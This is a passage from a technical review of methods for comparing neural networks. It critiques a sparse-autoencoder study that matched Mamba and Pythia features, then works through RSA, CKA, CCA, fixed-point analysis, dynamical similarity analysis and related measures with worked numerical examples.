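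The percentage depends almost entirely on the threshold, which Nagaraj and colleagues chose after seeing the range of scores. With a threshold of 0.42, no feature would count as aligned. If two features are on equally often, an overlap of 0.35 means that each is on at only 52% of the tokens where the other is. At 0.412, the highest overlap in the study, this rises to only 58%. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed range and that they did not compute how much overlap would arise by chance.

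Unrelated features can overlap a lot by chance. If a Mamba feature is active on a fraction a of tokens and an unrelated Pythia feature is active on a fraction b, their expected overlap is about ab / (a + b − ab).

| Mamba feature on | Pythia feature on | Expected overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.38 |
| 38% | 100% | 0.38 |

A Pythia feature that is on at every token would score 0.38 against any Mamba feature that is on at 38% of tokens, regardless of what either feature represents. The search also favours such features, because among unrelated candidates, the one that is on most often has the highest overlap.

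Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are on, so we cannot tell whether this happened. If all the Mamba features were on at 38% of tokens, about 4,700 would be active at once, and the autoencoder would not be sparse. But the scores look suspicious. Many of the matches that Wang and colleagues found were for single tokens, and two features that detect the same token should have an overlap near 1. None of the 12,288 Mamba features reached 0.42, and all but three fell within a band of about 0.06. One always-active Pythia feature would produce such a band if most Mamba features were on at 35% to 41% of tokens.

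The different dictionary sizes offer a more favourable explanation. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses how one dictionary can split a feature that another keeps whole. If three Pythia features divide the tokens where one Mamba feature is on equally between them, each has an overlap of 0.33 with it, although together they match it perfectly. Pythia's dictionary is 2.7 times as large, so some splitting is likely, but it is hard to see why nearly every feature would split in the same proportion. Counting how many different Pythia features served as best matches would help decide between the explanations, because if a few always-active features were responsible, they would appear repeatedly.

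The three features below the threshold are also weak evidence about Mamba's memory. One responded most strongly to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that it resets the recurrent state. Another responded to web addresses, hyphens and table entries, while its closest Pythia match responded to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited state causes this mixture, but acknowledge that a smaller dictionary could also force unrelated patterns into one feature. The feature descriptions come from the strongest activations, but the overlap gives weak activations equal weight, so a description may fit only a small part of what the overlap measures.

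Nagaraj and colleagues also took their features from the residual stream, so even a perfect match would not show what Mamba's recurrent state contains.

### What a sound baseline would be

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a general way to estimate how much similarity arises by chance. The researcher shuffles one model's data so that its activations no longer correspond to the same inputs as the other model's, then recomputes the score. If the reported score is the best of many comparisons, the researcher must repeat the whole search for each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same rule.

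A researcher could shuffle whole passages of 1,024 tokens, so that Mamba's activities on one passage line up with Pythia's on another. This preserves how often each feature is on and how long it stays on. After each of, say, 1,000 shuffles, the researcher would record the best of each Mamba feature's 32,768 overlaps with Pythia features. A Mamba feature would pass if its real best overlap exceeded 95% of its shuffled ones. About 614 of the 12,288 Mamba features would pass by chance, so only a much larger number would be evidence of agreement. An always-active Pythia feature would not help a Mamba feature pass, because their overlap is the same before and after shuffling.

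A second shuffle, which exchanges Pythia's activities only between occurrences of the same token, could test whether the agreement goes beyond word identity. Two features that both detect "the" would still match perfectly, but features that depend on earlier words would lose their match. The difference between the real and shuffled scores would measure the agreement that depends on context, which a fixed embedding cannot provide.

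The comparison also needs a realistic upper limit, such as the score between two autoencoders trained on the same model. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) also tested features from a Pythia model with randomised weights, which helps show how much agreement comes from training the language model. When comparing transformers, they removed pairs in which several features had the same match and pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens. About 10% to 30% of pairs usually remained.

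Matching a feature to several others would handle cases where one feature splits into several, just as regression can match one unit to several. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other dictionary so that the total dissimilarity is as low as possible. They also calculate how uncertain the result is given the documents sampled.

### Features of the recurrent state

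Comparing memories would require features of the recurrent state itself. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the states of several recurrent models. In many layers of the main model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the state is a matrix, and each token adds the product of two vectors to it. Young gave the learned features the same form so that one feature could replace what a token adds.

Young replaced the model's own update with the most active feature at 4,851 positions. In 92.4% of cases, this disturbed the final predictions less than deleting the update did. The figure was 88.1% in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. The features therefore capture something the rest of the network can use, which a match in activity alone does not establish.

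The individual features were much less stable. When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same model from a different starting point, the numbers of features of each broad type were similar, but only about 1% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9. This is a strict test. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have perpendicular directions and still be active at exactly the same times, so correlating the features' activities could reveal more matches. But as long as two autoencoders trained on the same model's state have so few matching features, a low match between the states of two models would be weak evidence that their memories differ.

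## Comparing the geometry and dynamics of whole networks

Matching features one at a time is unreliable if even two autoencoders trained on the same state share few features. A researcher can instead compare how two networks arrange the same set of inputs, without matching individual features or units. Neighbour overlap does this using only the few inputs nearest to each one, while three other measures use all the inputs.

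### Three measures of geometry

Suppose both networks process the same n inputs. The researcher stores the first network's internal vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the second network's as the rows of Y, then subtracts each column's mean.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every two rows of X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists:

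RSA = corr(‖x_i − x_j‖, ‖y_i − y_j‖) over all pairs i < j

For 100 inputs, each list has 4,950 distances. Rotating either network's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Researchers also use other distances, such as one minus the correlation between two vectors.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has the same two properties. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

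where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If RSA compares centred dot products between inputs instead of distances, it is equivalent to CKA, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) note in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

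ρ_1 = max over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb)

Canonical correlation analysis finds the two weighted sums of units, one from each network, that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Any invertible linear map of the states leaves the score unchanged, because the weights can undo it. A direction in which the states hardly vary therefore counts as much as the one in which they vary most. For this reason, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping 95% or 99% of the total variance.

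A small example shows how the measures differ. Four inputs vary in tense and number, and the first network stores each property in its own unit as +1 or −1, so its hidden states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The table compares this network with three versions of a second network.

| Second network | RSA | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vectors, rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every number multiplied by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
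| Only the first unit multiplied by 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |

In the last row, the diagonal entries are 40 and 4 for XᵀY, 4 and 4 for XᵀX, and 400 and 4 for YᵀY. CKA is therefore 1,616 / (5.66 × 400.02), or 0.71.

SVCCA can give two different scores for the same row. The second unit now accounts for just under 1% of the variance, so a 99% threshold removes it and leaves one perfectly correlated pair of directions. Averaging over the remaining pairs gives 1, but the formula in *SVCCA* (2017) divides the sum of the correlations by the number of units in the smaller layer, which gives 0.5.

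CCA also needs many more inputs than units. With 400 inputs and 500 units per network, it would normally find perfect correlations even between two sets of random numbers.

The right measure depends on the vectors being compared. Word embeddings and the recurrent states of simple state-space models can undergo any invertible linear map without changing the model's behavior, provided the other weights are adjusted to match. RSA and CKA can therefore score two identically behaving models below 1, while CCA always scores them 1. For the hidden units of a tanh network, all three measures are too lenient because they ignore rotations that would change what the network computes, so a score of 1 does not mean that one network's hidden states could replace the other's.

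### An LSTM language model and LSTM taggers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, used SVCCA to follow a two-layer LSTM language model as it learned from 227 million words of Wikipedia. They also trained one-layer LSTMs, called taggers, to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech, its semantic category or its topic (which of 100 articles it came from). After each of the language model's 50 passes through the training text, they compared its layers with those of the finished taggers. They reasoned that a language model that represents parts of speech should resemble a network trained to predict them.

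A second language model with different starting weights provided a realistic upper limit. Its score when compared with the first model never rose above about 0.64. Taggers trained on shuffled labels provided a lower limit. Their scores were above zero, probably because they still read the same sentences as the language model.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech. Its similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech early and topic later. Both taggers learned from the same articles, so the text cannot explain the difference. But the topic tagger was right only 36% of the time, so even a language model that represented topic very well might not resemble it closely.

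The language model was also less similar to the real topic tagger than to one trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model had discarded the context needed to identify a topic. Whatever the cause, the score does not measure how much information about topic the model contains. The ranking also changed when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one. Similarity to the tagger for broad parts of speech dropped sharply, and a tagger with 36 finer categories became the most similar to the language model.

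The embedding layers of the language model and the taggers started out very similar and became less so, while the recurrent layers became more similar over training as a whole. Saphra and Lopez suggest that embeddings first capture simple properties that help with any language task, then specialise. Layers were more similar to the same layer in the second language model than to other layers in their own model. This is direct evidence that embeddings and hidden states arrange the same words differently, and the comparison does not depend on their coordinates.

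Saphra and Lopez also trained probes after each pass. The probes' accuracy hardly changed while the language model improved, so they concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. But the flat accuracy may have correctly reflected that the information the probes used hardly changed. If the probes mostly identified the current word, that information was available from the start. SVCCA measures the arrangement of all the states, which can change a great deal without changing what a probe can extract.

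### Many networks trained on the same task

All three measures give the same score after shuffling the rows of X and Y in the same way. They therefore ignore the order of the states, although a recurrent network works by turning one state into the next.

One way to study this process is to find the network's fixed points, the states that don't change from one step to the next while the input stays constant. Consider a single unit with the update h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t). Without input, its fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The points at −0.96 and 0.96 are stable because a small push away from either one shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step. The point at 0 is unstable because a small push away from it doubles at each step. With two stable points, the unit can store one bit. An input of 3 for one step moves it from −0.96 to about 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96.

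*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared the geometry and fixed points of 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures (simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a related gated design), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random initialisations.

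In the first task, the network had to remember the last pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. SVCCA grouped the trained networks by architecture and by activation function (tanh or ReLU), and CKA gave similar results. The fixed points were much more alike across networks. A typical network had eight stable points, one for each combination of the three bits, and unstable points between them that steered the state to the right memory. Three independent copies of the one-bit unit would have the same kind of arrangement, with 27 fixed points, eight of them stable.

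To compare these arrangements, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave a table of transition probabilities for each network, and the tables differed little between architectures.

Part of this agreement follows from the task. A network that can hold three bits indefinitely needs at least eight separate states that persist without input. The researchers also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because those networks' tables could not be compared. Fewer than 10% of the networks were excluded, but they are the ones most likely to solve the task differently.

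The second task was to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. Every architecture developed one fixed point per frequency, and the state circled that point. The behaviour near the point matched the requested frequency well, with small differences between architectures.

In the third task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All the architectures stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points. Simple networks used one direction along which activity neither grew nor decayed, whereas gated networks spread the total over many such directions. The arrangement of fixed points in this task also differed between tanh and ReLU networks. The evidence for a shared solution is therefore strongest in the first two tasks.

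SVCCA also had a serious problem on the third task. It gave some untrained networks higher similarity scores with a trained tanh network than it gave a trained ReLU network, although only the trained networks could do the task. Any geometric comparison of recurrent networks therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the network's equations. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded states. DSA has four steps.

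1. At each time t, join the current state to the p states before it in one long vector.
2. Use singular value decomposition to reduce these vectors to r coordinates, scaled to have equal variance.
3. Fit the matrix A that best predicts the next coordinates from the current ones: v_(t+1) ≈ A v_t.
4. Compare the two networks' matrices after the best possible rotation or reflection C:

distance = min over C of ‖A_1 − C A_2 C⁻¹‖

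The delays in the first step add information that a single state may lack. Suppose a recorded unit follows a cosine wave with a period of 12 steps. A value of 0.5 could be rising or falling, so it does not determine the next value. With one delay, the rule x_(t+1) = 1.73 x_t − x_(t-1) is almost exact. When the current value is 0.5, the next is 0 if the previous value was 0.87, and 0.87 if the previous value was 0. Adding enough delays can also make many nonlinear systems approximately linear, which is why one matrix may describe the whole process.

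Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes analysis, a geometric method that rotates one network's states to fit the other's as closely as possible.

| Test | Delays | Rank r | DSA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory task | 75 | 100 | Distances near 0 | Groups networks by architecture |
| Three decision systems with the same average paths | 100 | 50 | Separates them almost perfectly | Cannot separate them |
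| A ring-shaped memory, increasingly bent | 10 | 1,000 | Stays between 0.05 and 0.12 | Distance rises |
| A line-shaped memory, gradually closed into a ring | 10 | 100 | Jumps to almost π/2 as the ring closes | No comparable jump |

The first result agrees with the fixed-point analysis. A low distance could also mean that DSA misses real differences, but the second and fourth tests make this less likely. The second test relied on random noise in the states, because each system responded differently when noise pushed it off its usual path. Averaging the paths would have removed this evidence.

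### The same dynamics at a distance of 0.31

DSA allows only rotations and reflections in its last step, so it can assign a positive distance to two descriptions of the same process. Consider the matrices

| A, row by row | B, row by row |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The matrix P with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) converts one description into the other, since B = P A P⁻¹. For example, A takes the state (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.5) and then to (0.81, 0.25). In the other coordinates, these three states are (0, 1), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.56, 0.25), which is the path B produces.

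The distance between A and B is 0.4 before any rotation and about 0.31 after the best one. Rotations and reflections cannot reduce it to 0 because they preserve angles, and the two directions that A shrinks without turning are perpendicular, while those of B are 45 degrees apart.

DSA's second step often prevents this problem. If the recorded states of two networks differ only by an invertible linear map, scaling their coordinates to equal variance leaves only a rotation or reflection between them, and the distance becomes 0. This requires keeping all the directions. A linear map can change which directions vary most, so keeping only the top r may select different information in each network. The scaling also doesn't remove nonlinear changes of coordinates.

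Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that a comparison should allow only those maps that come from a relabelling of states. Two systems f and g are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling h satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first. Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts from a family of candidate relabellings h_θ. For each one, it estimates the matrix P_θ that converts the measurements of one system into those of the other, then computes

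distance = min over θ of ‖P_θ F − G P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

where F and G are the two fitted matrices. For A and B, the distance is 0 as long as the candidates include the map P.

Ostrow and colleagues had already pointed out that DSA could search over all invertible matrices if the only question is whether two systems are conjugate. That would also give 0 for A and B. However, Godara and colleagues show that even the permitted rotations can be too lenient. In one of their examples, each step moves along an endless sequence of symbols by one place. The linear descriptions match exactly for sequences built from two symbols and for those built from three. But the move leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system, one for each symbol repeated forever, and three in the second, so no relabelling can make the systems the same.

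In their first experiment, Godara and colleagues compared ten versions of the logistic map, a simple equation whose behaviour ranges from steady to chaotic. They made a copy of each version and used a smooth curve to change its coordinates. A good measure should preserve the original pattern of distances. The correlation between the old and new distances stayed close to 1 with CSA but fell below 0.5 with DSA for the strongest changes. When they kept the coordinates but described the two sides of the comparison with different sets of mathematical functions, the correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

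They also tested DSA with 100 delays and a rank of 20. Conjugate systems should have a distance of 0. CSA gave distances of at most about 0.08, while DSA's reached 0.5 to 0.8 even after they were divided by the square root of the rank.

These results show that DSA can fail, but they make CSA look easier to use than it is. In every experiment, the researchers gave CSA a family of relabellings that contained the correct one. Each system had a single variable, and none was a trained network. For an LSTM with hundreds of units, nobody knows the right family in advance, and if the chosen family is too narrow, CSA will miss a real match, as DSA did.

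### A faster version of DSA

A population of 240 networks has 28,680 pairs to compare, and one DSA comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) modifies DSA to choose the rank automatically, by keeping only singular values larger than those expected from random noise, and offers three faster ways to search for the best rotation.

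To test the choice of rank, they simulated the Lorenz system, a chaotic process with three variables, and spread its values over 128 recorded dimensions. The method found the correct rank of 3 under moderate noise. On the ring and line tests, all three versions of fastDSA gave results similar to DSA's and ran about 15 times faster. These versions needed more search steps, but each step took much less time.

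The search can still miss the best rotation. In another test, Behrad and colleagues compared pairs of matrices that were exact rotations of each other, so the true distance was 0. For matrices larger than 2 × 2, two of the new search methods often failed to find a distance below 0.001. The third, which they recommend, succeeded more often than the original DSA. A small positive distance may therefore come from an incomplete search.

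Behrad and colleagues also compared fastDSA with a quick method that uses only the matrices' eigenvalues, which describe how fast the system grows, decays or oscillates along its special directions (eigenvectors). They built two nonlinear systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. FastDSA distinguished the two systems, while the eigenvalue method performed poorly. They count this as an advantage of fastDSA.

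The matrices A and B complicate this conclusion. They also have identical eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, and different special directions, yet they describe the same dynamics. When a linear system's eigenvalues are all different, changing only its special directions only changes the coordinates. For nonlinear systems, equal eigenvalues do not show whether the dynamics are the same, so the researcher needs other evidence that the two systems differ.

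### A recurrent network and a state-space model

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino take a different approach with metric similarity analysis (MSA). It measures how far a network's state moves when the input changes slightly. If J is the Jacobian of the state with respect to the input's underlying variables, then G = JᵀJ contains the squared sensitivities. For two networks with matrices G and G′, MSA solves G v = λ G′ v and computes

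distance = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max)

then averages this over the inputs. Suppose that the input has two variables. One network's state moves by 2 for a unit change in the first and by 1 for a unit change in the second, so G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The other network's state moves by 1 in both cases. The values of λ are 4 and 1, and the distance is 0.5. If the first network moved by 2 in both cases, the distance would be 0, because MSA ignores overall scale.

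MSA is also unaffected by bending a surface without stretching it. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled into a tube. By their formula, the Procrustes distance is 0.80 for one turn and 0.998 for ten, but the MSA distance is always 0.

They applied MSA to a simple recurrent network and a state-space model with two blocks. Both had to remember two angles, one after the other, and reproduce them after a delay of varying length. The possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which both models had to preserve during the delay.

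The geometry of this torus stayed similar throughout the delay in the recurrent network but changed considerably in the state-space model. This fits a known difference between the models. A nonlinear recurrent network can pull disturbed states back onto a ring or torus, but the state-space model cannot, because its memory is linear within each block. The matrices that update the state-space model's state do not depend on the input, unlike those in Mamba.

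The three measures disagreed when Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared trained and untrained models.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Distances between states | A trained recurrent network is as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one |
| DSA | Fitted dynamics | Untrained recurrent networks are most similar to trained state-space models |
| MSA | Sensitivity to inputs and change over time | Similarity depends on both architecture and training |

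Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prefer MSA because its result matches what they expected. The expectation is reasonable, but there is no independent measurement of how similar these networks are. MSA and DSA are also designed to measure different things. A nonlinear change of coordinates can preserve the dynamics exactly while stretching the distances between states, and MSA counts that stretching as a difference.

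Applying MSA to a language model would be hard because the method requires describing the possible inputs with a few continuous variables, such as two angles, and sentences have no such description. A researcher could move smoothly between a few chosen word embeddings, though most of the points in between would not be words.

### How settings and inputs change the score

The factors that affect how much trained networks vary can also depend on whether their geometry or dynamics is compared. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports four factors that influence how much networks differ in their dynamics, as measured by DSA. The same factors did not constrain differences in geometry, as measured by SVCCA, in the same way.

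Published DSA scores use different scales. For the matrices A and B, the basic formula gives 0.31. Ostrow and colleagues also use an angle between the matrices, which is 0.28 radians. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* divides the distance by the sum of the matrices' sizes, which gives 0.14.

The rank and the number of delays matter too. When Behrad and colleagues added strong noise to the ring-and-line test, the automatically chosen rank fell from 156 to 29, so their method described the same kind of network in much less detail. Too low a rank can remove a real difference, while too high a rank adds noise to the comparison. The length of the recordings limits the number of delays. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied DSA to trials of only six steps, which allows at most four delays, whereas some of Ostrow and colleagues' tests used 75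 or 100.

The inputs can have an even larger effect, because DSA fits a single matrix to all the changes in the recorded states, including those caused by the inputs. Suppose a network has a single unit with the update h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t. If the inputs are random and independent of each other, the best prediction of the next state is 0.5 times the current one. If each input is instead 0.9 times the previous input plus noise, the best multiplier is about 0.97, although the network has not changed.

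Adding a delay recovers both numbers, 0.5 and 0.9, but doesn't show which one belongs to the network. A network that keeps 0.9 of its state and receives inputs that keep 0.5 of theirs would produce states with exactly the same statistics if the two numbers were swapped. DSA would therefore find no difference between the two networks, even though one has a longer memory. This is a particular concern for language models, because neighbouring words in a text are strongly related.

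Bai and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on memory tasks, such as judging whether two objects match. Some models received symbols describing each object, and others received features from photographs. They then froze the symbol-trained models' recurrent weights and gave these models photographic features. Under DSA, the dynamics of these models differed from those of the photograph-trained models no more than the photograph-trained models differed from one another. Much of the apparent difference between learned memories therefore came from the inputs.

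The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* addresses this by separating a system's recurrent dynamics from the effects of its inputs before comparing them. In the one-unit example, predicting h_t from both h_(t-1) and x_t recovers the correct value of 0.5. The same approach could in principle work for a recurrent language model, because the researcher knows which word embedding the network receives at each step.
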